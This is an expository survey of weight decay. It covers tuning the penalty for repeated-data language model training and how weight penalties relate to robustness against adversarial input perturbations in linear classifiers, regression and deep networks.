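With repeated data, the better choice depends on the computing budget, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training takes about 6ND of them. With 250 million unique tokens, the four-constant formula puts the crossover near 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Below that, λ = 0.1 should do better, and above it λ = 1.0. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training, for each λ, the model size and number of epochs that the formula recommends:

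| Unique tokens | FLOP | λ = 0.1: model, epochs | Perplexity | λ = 1.0: model, epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3 × 10^18 | 350M, 6 | 23.38 | 350M, 6 | 22.93 |
| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | 700M, 5 | 22.91 | 550M, 6 | 21.66 |
| 250M | 1 × 10^19 | 3B, 2 | 23.13 | 1B, 6 | 20.34 |
| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | 700M, 5 | 18.52 | 830M, 4 | 18.75 |
| 500M | 3 × 10^19 | 5B, 2 | 18.16 | 2.5B, 4 | 16.63 |

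With 250 million tokens and a weight decay of λ = 0.1, doubling the training compute from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP made the model slightly worse. With λ = 1.0, the extra compute still helped, and the final perplexity was 20.34, compared with 23.13 for λ = 0.1.

The 12% difference is between models of different sizes trained for different numbers of epochs. At λ = 0.1, repeating data does so much harm that the best choice under the formula is 3 billion parameters and two epochs, while at λ = 1.0 it is 1 billion parameters and six epochs. The comparison is fair for an engineer with a fixed budget, who would choose the model size and number of epochs to suit λ, but it doesn't isolate how much λ reduces overfitting.

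With more unique text, it takes more computation before λ = 1.0 becomes the best of the four values. This happens at 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP with 100 million unique tokens, and at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about thirteen times as much, with 400 million.

### How much text can a better λ replace?

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model one can train on 200 million tokens with no limit on computing. Their baseline used weight decay with λ = 0.1 and a tuned learning rate and number of epochs. It soon overfit. The loss of a model with 300 million parameters fell and then rose as they added epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The baseline's best loss was 3.75.

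They then tuned λ as well, continuing the search until no change to a single setting improved the model. The best λ was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion, which is 32 times the usual value. With these settings every increase in size lowered the loss, as Nakkiran and colleagues had proved for linear models with the best penalty. The losses closely follow

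loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions, so an extremely large model should approach 3.43.

Kim and colleagues estimated how many more tokens the baseline would need to reach the same loss. To reach the limit of 3.43, it would need 2.29 times as many, though this figure relies on extrapolation. For the actual model with 1.4 billion parameters, the factor was 2.09, so a well-chosen λ let 200 million tokens achieve the loss that the baseline would need about 420 million to reach. The baseline had its own tuned learning rate and number of epochs, so most of this saving must come from weight decay.

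The paper's headline figure of 5.17 also requires ensembling, or training several models separately and averaging their outputs. The members of a large ensemble did best with half the weight decay and twice the epochs that suited a single model. This makes sense if weight decay serves to limit variance, because averaging already removes much of it, so each member can overfit more without hurting the ensemble.

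The values of λ in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the shrinkage per step also depends on the learning rate. Kim and colleagues' strongest setting, with a peak learning rate of 0.001, shrinks the weights by 0.32% per step, while λ = 1.0 in Lovelace and colleagues' runs shrinks them by 0.02%.

Xu and colleagues repeated this kind of search for five model sizes and several amounts of text. The best values of λ were:

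| Parameters | 100M tokens | 200M tokens | 400M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72M | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 140M | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 257M | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 664M | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.4B | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

For four of the five model sizes, the best weight decay fell to a quarter of its value when the amount of text quadrupled, as it would in linear regression with an average loss. The close match is surprising, since weight decay in AdamW is not an L2 penalty and the best number of epochs also changed. The search also tested only values a factor of two apart, which would hide small deviations. Still, this scaling gives engineers a sensible first guess when the amount of text changes. It also means that the usual weight decay of 0.1 can be right for a small model with enough text and wrong by a factor of 32 for a large model with too little.

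### Are diffusion language models better with little data?

A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, using the text on both sides of each gap. The hidden tokens change every epoch, so the model never gets quite the same prediction task twice. Several studies in 2025 found that diffusion models outperform autoregressive ones when training text is scarce, and some researchers attributed this advantage to the method itself.

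Weight decay accounts for much of the difference. The earlier comparisons had used λ = 0.1 for both kinds of model, which is too weak for an autoregressive model on repeated text. In June 2026 Xu and colleagues compared them again on 100 million tokens, with these validation losses:

| Training method | 140M parameters | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, λ = 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
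| Diffusion, λ = 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

At 257 million parameters, the diffusion model's loss was 0.28 lower than the autoregressive model's with the usual λ and 0.06 higher with strong decay. The 0.06 gap may not reflect a real difference, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss. Also, the learning rate and number of epochs were retuned along with λ for the autoregressive models, while only λ was changed for the diffusion models. Some of the autoregressive gain may therefore come from the learning rate.

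Diffusion models also seem to need weight decay less. When Ni and colleagues trained diffusion models for 96 epochs, removing weight decay made little difference, though the models trained with it still ended slightly better.

Hiding tokens appears to reduce loss beyond what weight decay achieves alone. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models with strong weight decay, and adding partly hidden copies of the text to the originals lowered the largest model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this has the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much unique text.

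Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, had already reached a similar view from benchmark scores. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Increasing λ from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the autoregressive model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 50.0%, compared with 48.1% for the diffusion model. Weight decay was therefore a good remedy for overfitting in this experiment, but dropout in the feed-forward layers was better, with an average accuracy of 51.3%.

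### From validation loss to use

Lower validation loss usually came with better benchmark results, but not always. In Lovelace and colleagues' test with 250 million tokens and 3 × 10^18 FLOP, λ = 1.0 had the better perplexity but a very slightly worse average over 19 language tasks. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the validation loss of the λ = 0.1 model began to rise after about 28 epochs, but its benchmark scores did not begin to fall until about 84. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended training well before the model reached its best benchmark scores.

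All these models are small. The largest with a tuned λ had 1.4 billion parameters, and Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their formula holds at the scale of leading models. If it does hold, overfitting would be negligible in most very large runs. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, a second epoch would add 0.01P, or about 0.0002 nats, to the loss. The increase would be larger for a small collection, such as mathematics or a rare language, repeated many times within a larger mixture.

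None of the five studies measured how models behave under attack, and we can't infer from a lower loss on ordinary validation text how a model will respond to a prompt altered to mislead it. Whether weight decay stops a model from reproducing its training text is another separate question.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The little evidence available does not suggest that a weight penalty helps most here, although one might expect it to, since the model has billions of parameters and perhaps only a few thousand examples to learn from.

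The closest test is by Kim and colleagues, who continued training Llama 3.2 3B, Meta's 3-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. They found that weight decay did not help, but smaller batches and repeated epochs raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 30.6% to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight models reached 40.6%.

One likely reason is that 4 billion tokens is not a very small dataset. The model had 0.75 parameters per unique token, compared with 7 for the largest model in their experiments on 200 million tokens. If Lovelace and colleagues' formula applied, an extra epoch at λ = 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.02 nats for the first model and 0.16 nats for the second.

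Real fine-tuning sets are often much smaller, but training on them is too short for weight decay to have much effect. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a λ of 0.1 and 1,000 training steps, AdamW's weight decay shrinks the weights by only 0.1% in total. A λ large enough to matter would pull the weights towards zero and away from their pretrained values, which store most of what the model has learned. Penalizing the distance from those values instead would avoid this.

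The formula for repeated data gives unrealistic results for such small datasets. For 3 billion parameters and a million tokens, it predicts that one extra epoch would increase the loss by 69 nats, even though guessing uniformly among 32,000 possible tokens gives a loss of only about 10. Anyone fine-tuning on a small dataset therefore has to compare values of λ on held-out examples, and should include zero.

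## When is a weight penalty exactly a defence against perturbed inputs?

A perturbation can change a linear classifier's score by at most the perturbation's size times a norm of the weights, so penalising that norm is an obvious defence. Under fairly strict conditions, this penalty gives exactly the same classifier as training against an attacker, but the usual L2 penalty often doesn't meet those conditions.

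### The worst perturbation of a linear score

A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b and predicts the label y = 1 if the score is positive and y = −1 if it is negative. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the margin changes by y(w·δ). The largest drop the attacker can cause with a perturbation of size ε is

ε||w||_*, where ||w||_* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ||δ|| ≤ 1.

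This quantity ||w||_* is the dual norm of w, and it depends on the norm that limits the attacker.

- Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every input by ε. The best attack moves each input against the sign of its weight, so the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm.
- Under an ℓ2 limit, the best attack moves the input along w itself. The damage is ε times the ℓ2 norm.
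- Under an ℓ1 limit, only the total change counts, so the best attack changes only the input with the largest weight. The damage is ε times the ℓ∞ norm.

An ℓ∞ attack therefore matches an L1 penalty, and an ℓ2 attack matches an L2 penalty. Compare a model that has 100 weights of 0.1 with one that has a single weight of 1. Both weight vectors have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so an L2 penalty treats them alike. A perturbation of size 0.1 lowers their margins by:

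| Limit on the perturbation | 100 weights of 0.1 | One weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A linear model's prediction does not change under any perturbation of size ε if its margin is larger than ε||w||_*. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so FGSM finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation in its single step. A linear model's error under FGSM is therefore its worst-case error under ℓ∞ perturbations of that size.

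### The theorem for support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), usually with a weight penalty. The hinge loss is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises in a straight line below that. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an attacker who moves the training inputs by δ₁, …, δₙ, where the sizes of all the moves add up to at most c. They proved that if no linear classifier gets every training example right, minimising the worst total loss under this attack is equivalent to minimising

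c||w||_* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

Moving an example by δ lowers its margin by at most ||δ|| times ||w||_*, and raises its hinge loss by no more than that. All the moves together can therefore add at most c||w||_*. The attacker can reach this limit by using the whole budget c on one misclassified example, because any drop in that example's margin raises its loss by the same amount. Suppose ||w||_* is 2 and c is 0.5. An example with a margin of −0.3 has a loss of 1.3, and moving it by 0.5 can raise the loss to 2.3. If the example's margin is 3, the same move only lowers the margin to 2, and the loss stays at zero.

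This is why the theorem assumes that the classes can't be separated. Every choice of w then misclassifies at least one example. If the classes can be separated, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the loss under attack.

The shared budget is a more serious restriction. In adversarial training, and in any test of robust error, the attacker may move every example by ε. With 1,000 training examples and a shared budget of c, the average move is at most c/1000. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor chose the shared budget because they considered it too pessimistic to assume that every example receives its worst disturbance at once. Their choice is reasonable for noise in the data, but not for an attacker who can alter every input the system receives.

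They also used the theorem to explain why penalties reduce overfitting. If we treat the test inputs as slightly moved copies of the training inputs, with a total movement of at most c, then the penalised training loss is an upper bound on the test loss. This argument doesn't require counting how many patterns the classifier could fit.

The theorem penalises the norm, while most SVMs penalise its square. For the ℓ2 norm, the two penalties give the same solutions at matched strengths. If training with (λ/2)||w||² produces weights of length ||w||, the matching budget is c = λ||w||, so λ = 0.1 and a length of 3 correspond to a budget of 0.3. The same λ can therefore correspond to different budgets on different datasets.

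### When a linear classifier can separate the classes

Models with more weights than training examples can usually separate their training data, so the SVM theorem doesn't apply to them. For this case, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) shows that, among linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the one with the smallest ||w||_* tolerates the largest perturbations without misclassifying any training example. As λ shrinks to zero, training with a penalty λ||w||_* produces weights whose direction approaches that of this classifier.

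The weakest penalty gives the most robust classifier because a tiny penalty is enough to select among classifiers that all fit the data, while a larger one starts to worsen the fit to some examples. The penalty also has to match the attack. In simulations with more inputs than examples, an L1 penalty gave the most robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and an L2 penalty the most to ℓ2 attacks, and the gap between penalties widened as the number of inputs per example grew.

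Gradient descent without a penalty also converges to the most robust direction for ℓ2 attacks. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, does the same for ℓ∞ attacks. All these guarantees apply to perturbations of the training examples, but a new example may lie much closer to the decision boundary.

### Errors in the inputs of a regression

In regression, researchers have studied attacks on the table of inputs, X. Let r = y − Xw be the residual, the list of the model's errors. El Ghaoui and Lebret studied this problem in 1997. If the attacker can add any table of disturbances whose squared entries sum to at most c², the largest possible length of the residual is

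||r||₂ + c||w||₂,

which is the ordinary residual length plus an L2-type penalty.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved the corresponding result for the Lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty. Here the attacker disturbs each column of X separately. A column holds the values of one input for all the examples, and its disturbance may have length up to c. Disturbing column i shifts the residual by a vector of length at most c|wᵢ|. The worst case is when all these shifts point in the same direction as the residual, so that the lengths add up to

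||r||₂ + c||w||₁.

If the residual is (3, 4), the weights are 2 and −1, and c is 0.5, the residual's length can grow from 5 to 5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.5.

Both results use the length of the residual, whereas ordinary least squares uses its square. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a theorem that the two versions of the Lasso have the same solutions at matched penalty strengths. When the loss is half the squared length, the matching strength is the disturbance limit c times the residual length at the solution. If that length is 5, a disturbance limit of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty strength of 2.5. Because the conversion depends on the residual length at the solution, one has to solve the problem to find it.

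*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) shows that the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, protects against disturbances both to single columns and to the whole table.

Disturbing columns isn't the same as attacking examples, however. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) separates the two cases: disturbing columns leads to a version of the Lasso, and disturbing rows, where each row is one example, leads to adversarial training. With squared error, an attack of size ε changes the loss on an example from error² to

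(|error| + ε||w||_*)².

Multiplying this out gives a term 2ε|error| · ||w||_*, so the effective penalty is larger for examples that the model fits badly, an effect that a fixed λ cannot reproduce in general.

With absolute error, the loss under attack is |error| + ε||w||_*, so a weight penalty is exactly equivalent to adversarial training in which each example is perturbed separately by up to ε. This requires no assumption about the data. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* includes this among its exact cases. It is the closest match between a penalty and the usual attack, but few engineers use absolute error for classification.

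### Random noise and the L2 penalty

Bishop showed in 1995 that training on inputs with a little random noise has the same effect as adding a penalty. For a linear model with squared error this takes one line to prove. If every input receives independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², the prediction shifts by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ²||w||², so

expected squared error = (w·x + b − y)² + σ²||w||².

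With the average loss defined earlier, ridge regression with λ = σ² is the same as training on infinitely many noisy copies of the data. A λ of 0.01 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every input. For non-linear networks, Bishop's result holds only approximately, for small noise. The penalty then applies to the gradient of the output with respect to the input instead of to the weights.

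A classifier that copes well with random noise, such as that from a camera, may have almost no protection against a deliberate attack. In the model with 100 weights of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input typically shifts the score by about 0.1, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who changes every input by 0.1 can shift it by 1.0. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a linear classifier with d inputs tolerates random perturbations longer than adversarial ones by a factor proportional to √d. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, √d is 28.

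### A penalty inside the loss

Adversarial training of a linear classifier needs no search for perturbations, because the worst one is known. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e^(−margin)). Under an ℓ∞ attack this becomes

log(1 + e^(−(margin − ε||w||₁))),

while an ordinary L1 penalty gives

log(1 + e^(−margin)) + λ||w||₁.

The objectives for adversarial training and ℓ1-penalised training both contain the ℓ1 norm of the weights, but adversarial training puts it inside the loss, while the penalty is added outside. If ||w||₁ is 10 and both ε and λ are 0.1, the norm term equals 1 in each objective.

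| Margin | Loss without attack | Added by the attack | Added by the L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 1 |

Adversarial training and an L1 penalty nearly agree for badly misclassified examples. When a prediction is correct and confident, the adversarial term inside the loss has almost no effect, while the L1 penalty stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be an advantage of adversarial training, since its penalty could disappear once the model is good enough.

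It also means that adversarial training doesn't necessarily keep the weights small. If every training example has a positive margin even under attack, doubling w and b doubles every margin and lowers the loss further. The weights can then grow indefinitely, and only their direction affects which class the model predicts.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, object that the penalty inside the loss vanishes only when ε is small. When ε is large, the attacked margins are negative for much of training, and the penalty acts on nearly every example. They argue that in extreme cases the model may learn to prefer wrong answers, which can't happen with a penalty outside the loss. When they trained on MNIST digits with ε = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, training failed. No classifier could have succeeded, because this attacker can turn every picture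 into the same uniform grey.

### Why shrinking the weights is not enough

Halving w and b halves every margin, but it also halves the amount an attack can change the score. The boundary between the two classes and each input's distance from it stay the same. Small weights therefore give no protection by themselves, which seems to undermine the case for a penalty.

Tanay and Griffin (2018) argue in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* that the penalty works by changing the direction of w. The length of w determines which examples contribute to the loss. When w is long, most correctly classified examples have margins well above 1 and a hinge loss of zero. Training then turns the boundary to accommodate the few that are still wrong, even if this brings it close to many of the others. When w is short, every margin is below 1 and all the examples contribute. Minimising the loss then means maximising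 the average distance from the examples to the boundary, with distances for misclassified examples counted as negative.

For classes of equal size, this average distance is

½D cos θ,

where D is the distance between the means of the two classes and θ is the angle between w and the line joining those means. If D is 2, the average distance is 1 when w points along that line, 0.5 at an angle of 60 degrees and 0.17 at 80 degrees.

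In ridge regression, the penalty can change the direction of w. In the earlier worked example, λ = 1 multiplied the weight in the wide direction by 0.91 and the weight in the narrow direction by 0.09. If both weights are 1 without a penalty, the penalty reduces the angle between w and the wide direction from 45 degrees to about 6. For an example at (3, 0), with no bias, the distance to the boundary rises from 2.1 to 3.0, entirely because the weights shrink unevenly.

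Tanay and Griffin suggest that boundaries tilt because the model overfits noisy examples. They tested this with SVMs on every pair of MNIST digits, using 3,000 training images per digit and 81 values of λ for each pair. Training error was lowest with a weak penalty, the average distance to the boundary was largest with a strong one, and test error was lowest in between. Choosing λ by clean test error will therefore usually give a weaker penalty than the one that maximizes the average distance. But very strong penalties leave the bias badly adjusted and produce many errors. The tilt was worse for digits that are hard to tell apart, such as 7 and 9, than for 0 and 1.

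Faghri and colleagues found that the weakest penalty gave the most robust classifier. This is compatible with Tanay and Griffin's result because they measured different distances from the decision boundary. Faghri and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest training example when all examples are correctly classified, while Tanay and Griffin measured the average distance. A strong penalty can increase the average while leaving a few examples on the wrong side of the boundary.

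### Threes against sevens

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered test digits, but 99% of them under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25, which changes each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. Galloway and colleagues repeated the test with weight penalties.

| Training | Clean error | FGSM error |
|---|---|---|
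| Goodfellow and colleagues' model | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2, λ = 0.05, starting from the class means | 4% | 59% |
| L2, λ = 3.25, from scratch | about 4% | 64% |
| L1, λ = 3.25, from scratch | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

The drop from 99% to 59% is less direct evidence for the penalty than it appears. That run's weights started as the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and this starting point alone cut the FGSM error by 39 points. Galloway and colleagues say that training from scratch with an L2 penalty ends at roughly the same weights. The two runs with λ = 3.25 are better evidence because they started from random weights and still cut the FGSM error by 35 and 56 points.

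L1 did better than L2, as expected for an ℓ∞ attack because ℓ1 is the dual norm of ℓ∞, although the same λ doesn't make the two penalties equally strong. With λ = 32, L1 reduced the FGSM error to 25%, slightly below the error with FGSM training.

The penalised models are still far from secure, since errors of 59% and 64% are worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The attack is severe, though, and Galloway and colleagues note that some of the altered digits are ambiguous even to people.

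The next experiment used a different attack, which sets a few pixels to full brightness where the weights are most extreme. A few pixels reduced the FGSM-trained model to chance, and its plotted accuracy reached the horizontal axis at about 20 of the 784 pixels. A model with no defence withstood this attack but not FGSM. The model with the L2 penalty did reasonably well against both.

Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is the sounder method, but at least part of the difference probably comes from the choice of norm. Changing k pixels by at most 1 can lower the margin by the sum of the k largest absolute weights. FGSM training reduces the sum of all the absolute weights but can leave a few large ones. A strong L1 penalty tends to do the same, so it may have the same weakness. The experiment is better evidence for using L2 when the type of attack is unknown than for preferring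 penalties to adversarial training in general. It covers only a linear model on an easy task. The CIFAR-10 tests used deep networks, for which the exact formula does not hold.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

Defending against an attacker who wants to change as few features as possible calls for a different penalty. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) studied two such cases in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. A spammer wants to add or remove only a few words, so that the message stays readable. Someone hiding malicious code in a PDF file can easily add keywords but can't remove them without breaking the file. They modelled both as attacks with an ℓ1 limit. The matching penalty is on the ℓ∞ norm of the weights, which is the largest absolute weight. This penalty tends to make the weights equal in size, so the attacker has to change many features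 to have much effect.

In one study, SVMs were trained with several penalties on 200 word features for spam and 114 keyword counts for PDF files, assuming an attacker who knew the classifier completely. In both tasks, detection declined most slowly with the ℓ∞ penalty as the attacker changed more features. But this penalty leaves almost every weight nonzero, which is a problem on small devices. A mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ penalties gave much sparser models that were still reasonably secure.

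Matching the norms is not always best on new data, though. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) compares upper bounds on robust test error for linear classifiers with small ℓ1 norms and with small ℓ2 norms. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the better choice also depends on how many inputs matter and how many are non-zero.

Suppose there are 512 inputs, and every non-zero input value and non-zero true weight is 1. If only 4 of the true weights are non-zero, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε adds 4ε to the ℓ1 bound and 45ε to the ℓ2 bound, leaving out a factor common to both. The ℓ1 norm, which is matched to the attack, is then clearly better as ε grows. If all 512 true weights are non-zero but each example has only 4 non-zero inputs, the attack adds 512ε to both bounds. The part of each bound that doesn't depend on the attack is about 1,900 for ℓ1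 and 45 for ℓ2, so the L2 penalty is the better choice, even against an ℓ∞ attack. An L1 penalty tends to remove weights, which does harm when the true rule uses all of them.

Tsilivis and colleagues ran simulations without an explicit penalty, combining adversarial training with either coordinate descent, which favours a small ℓ1 norm, or gradient descent, which favours a small ℓ2 norm. When all the weights and inputs were non-zero, the two methods generalised about equally well without an attack. Under an ℓ∞ attack with few training examples, the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy was over 20 points larger with gradient descent. The bounds had predicted little difference in this case, so they are only a rough guide. The choice of norm no longer mattered when ε was close to the largest value at which a linear classifier could still fit the training data, because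 all the methods then found the same boundary.

### Classes that are too close together

Sometimes no linear classifier is both accurate and robust, whatever the penalty. Tanay and Griffin's formula implies that the average distance to the boundary can't exceed half the distance between the class means. Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar bound for every linear classifier with a low error.

Their example uses small pictures that each contain one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A person would tell the classes apart by the line's direction, but a linear classifier can't. Every pixel lies on exactly one vertical and one horizontal line, so the average pictures of the two classes differ only by this small shift in brightness.

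Total brightness still separates the classes perfectly. With pictures of 5 × 5 pixels and a = 0.01, the most robust linear classifier that makes no errors has every input 0.05 from the boundary, so changing each pixel by 0.01 is enough to reach the boundary. Turning a vertical line into a horizontal one means changing eight pixels by about 1 each, a perturbation of length 2.8, which is more than fifty times that distance.

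A weight penalty can't solve this problem, because it only selects among linear classifiers and even the best of them is fragile. Fawzi and colleagues show that a classifier that also uses products of pairs of pixels can recognise the direction of a line in a 2 × 2 picture, and that fooling it takes a visible change to the line. They conclude that adversarial examples arise when a classifier is not flexible enough for its task. Deep networks are far more flexible, but Szegedy and colleagues had already found that imperceptible perturbations fool them too.

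## Do smaller weights make deep networks robust?

In the few direct experiments on image networks, an L2 penalty usually made the networks slightly harder to attack, but adversarial training helped much more. Small enough weights limit how much a change in the input can change a deep network's output. They also shrink the network's margins, though, so a smaller change in output is enough to change a prediction.

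### The argument for small weights

For a linear classifier, the dual norm of the weights gives the exact damage an attack can do. For a deep network, the weights give only an upper limit, through the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change that the network can show. A ReLU unit never enlarges a change, and a weight matrix enlarges it by at most its spectral norm. A change that passes through every layer therefore grows by at most the product of the spectral norms:

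Lipschitz constant ≤ ||W₁|| · ||W₂|| · … · ||W_ℓ||.

Ten layers with a spectral norm of 1.5 each give a Lipschitz bound of about 58, compared with about 0.35 if each norm is 0.9. An attacker can reduce the margin most by lowering the correct class's score and raising another's, but the reduction is at most √2 times the Lipschitz constant times the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. For a perturbation of size 0.5, a margin of 0.25 is enough to guarantee that the prediction won't change in the network with norms of 0.9, while the same guarantee requires a margin of about 41 in the network with norms of 1.5.

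An L2 penalty limits the spectral norms because the sum of a matrix's squared weights equals the sum of its squared singular values, and the spectral norm is the largest singular value. If a layer's squared weights add up to 0.81, its spectral norm can't exceed 0.9. But this control is weak for large matrices. A 256 × 256 matrix whose singular values are all 1 has a spectral norm of 1 and squared weights that add up to 256, while another matrix of the same size with the same sum could have a spectral norm of 16.

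Galloway and colleagues trace this argument to Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in neural networks and suggested a link with the Lipschitz constant. Cisse and colleagues made the link explicit in 2017.

### How loose the bound is

The product of the layers' spectral norms equals the network's true Lipschitz constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 3. The product of the spectral norms is 9, but the two layers together multiply each input by only 1.5. For five such pairs in a row, the product is about 59,000, while the true constant is at most 7.6.

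Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, show how large the gap can become. They trained a language model with 145 million parameters while limiting the norm of every weight matrix. With limits loose enough to match an ordinary transformer's 39.4% accuracy at predicting the next token, the model had a Lipschitz bound of 10^264. Yet its largest activation (the output of an internal unit) on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Tightening the limits until the bound was 10 cut the accuracy to 21.2%. The exact Lipschitz constant is too hard to compute for networks of this size.

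The product formula does not apply to an ordinary transformer. Its attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so their sensitivity has no upper limit over all possible inputs. Newhouse and colleagues had to rescale the attention scores, remove layer normalisation and change the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, before they could calculate any bound. If a layer passes its input on unchanged, the residual connection doubles it, and a stack of such layers doubles it every time.

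Batch normalisation further weakens the connection between weight size and a network's sensitivity, since shrinking the weights in the layer before it doesn't change how a perturbation affects the network's output.

### Halving every layer

A more basic objection, familiar from linear classifiers, is that shrinking the weights can leave robustness unchanged, even if the bound is tight. Halving all the weights in a four-layer ReLU network without biases divides every score by 16, because each layer contributes a factor of two. The network still makes the same predictions on every input, including every perturbed one.

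Suppose the margin on a picture was 8 and a perturbation of size 1 could lower it by 4. After the halving, the margin is 0.5 and the same perturbation lowers it by 0.25. In both cases the attacker needs a perturbation of size 2. Robustness depends on the network's sensitivity relative to its margin. Newhouse and colleagues repeat a remark by Béthune and colleagues that dividing any classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A small constant alone is therefore not evidence of robustness.

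Galloway and colleagues accept this objection. They extend Tanay and Griffin's argument about linear classifiers to deep networks, but only by analogy. They propose that weight decay helps by giving correctly classified examples more influence on training. With two classes and a margin of 8, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9997, and the example has almost no further influence on the weights. With a margin of 0.5, the probability is 0.62, so the example continues to influence them.

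### Directions that the data leave free

An L2 penalty can also reduce a network's sensitivity without reducing its margins. Krogh and Hertz noted that without a penalty, weights on inputs that never vary in training keep their random starting values. The penalty shrinks these weights, which an attacker could otherwise exploit by changing those inputs.

Suppose that 3,000 inputs are zero in every training picture and that each has a weight of 0.02 left over from initialization in a linear score. The combined length of these weights is 0.02 × √3000, or about 1.1, so a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.5 can shift the score by about 0.55. If weight decay shrinks these weights to a tenth of their size, the possible shift falls to about 0.055, without changing the score of any unaltered training picture. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*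 (2023) proves a version of this for two-layer networks whose training data vary in fewer directions than they have input values. Standard training leaves large gradients at right angles to the data, and either smaller starting weights or a sufficiently strong L2 penalty makes the network more robust in those directions. The result does not cover directions in which the data vary.

If leftover weights matter, a network's starting weights should affect its robustness. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) found large effects. They trained networks on MNIST digits, starting from several common types of random weights. All the networks reached similar clean accuracy, but under a PGD attack with ε = 0.1, the best and worst differed in accuracy by about 60 percentage points. The researchers also tested graph networks, which classify linked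 items, on two collections of scientific papers linked by citations, using attacks that altered 10% to 40% of the links. Starting weights with a higher variance made these attacks more successful, by 5 to 15 points toward the upper end of that range.

Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. It limits the damage from a perturbation of size ε to

ε · Πᵢ (2^t ||Wᵢ,₀|| + 2^(t+1) ||Wᵢ,*||),

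where t is the number of epochs, Wᵢ,₀ is layer i's starting matrix and Wᵢ,* is the matrix that training approaches. For two layers with all these norms equal to 1, ten epochs give a limit of about 9.4 million times ε. Ennadir and colleagues note that a small learning rate makes the growth much slower. Even so, the norms of the weights at the end of training already give a bound that doesn't depend on t, so the formula can't establish that long training is harmful.

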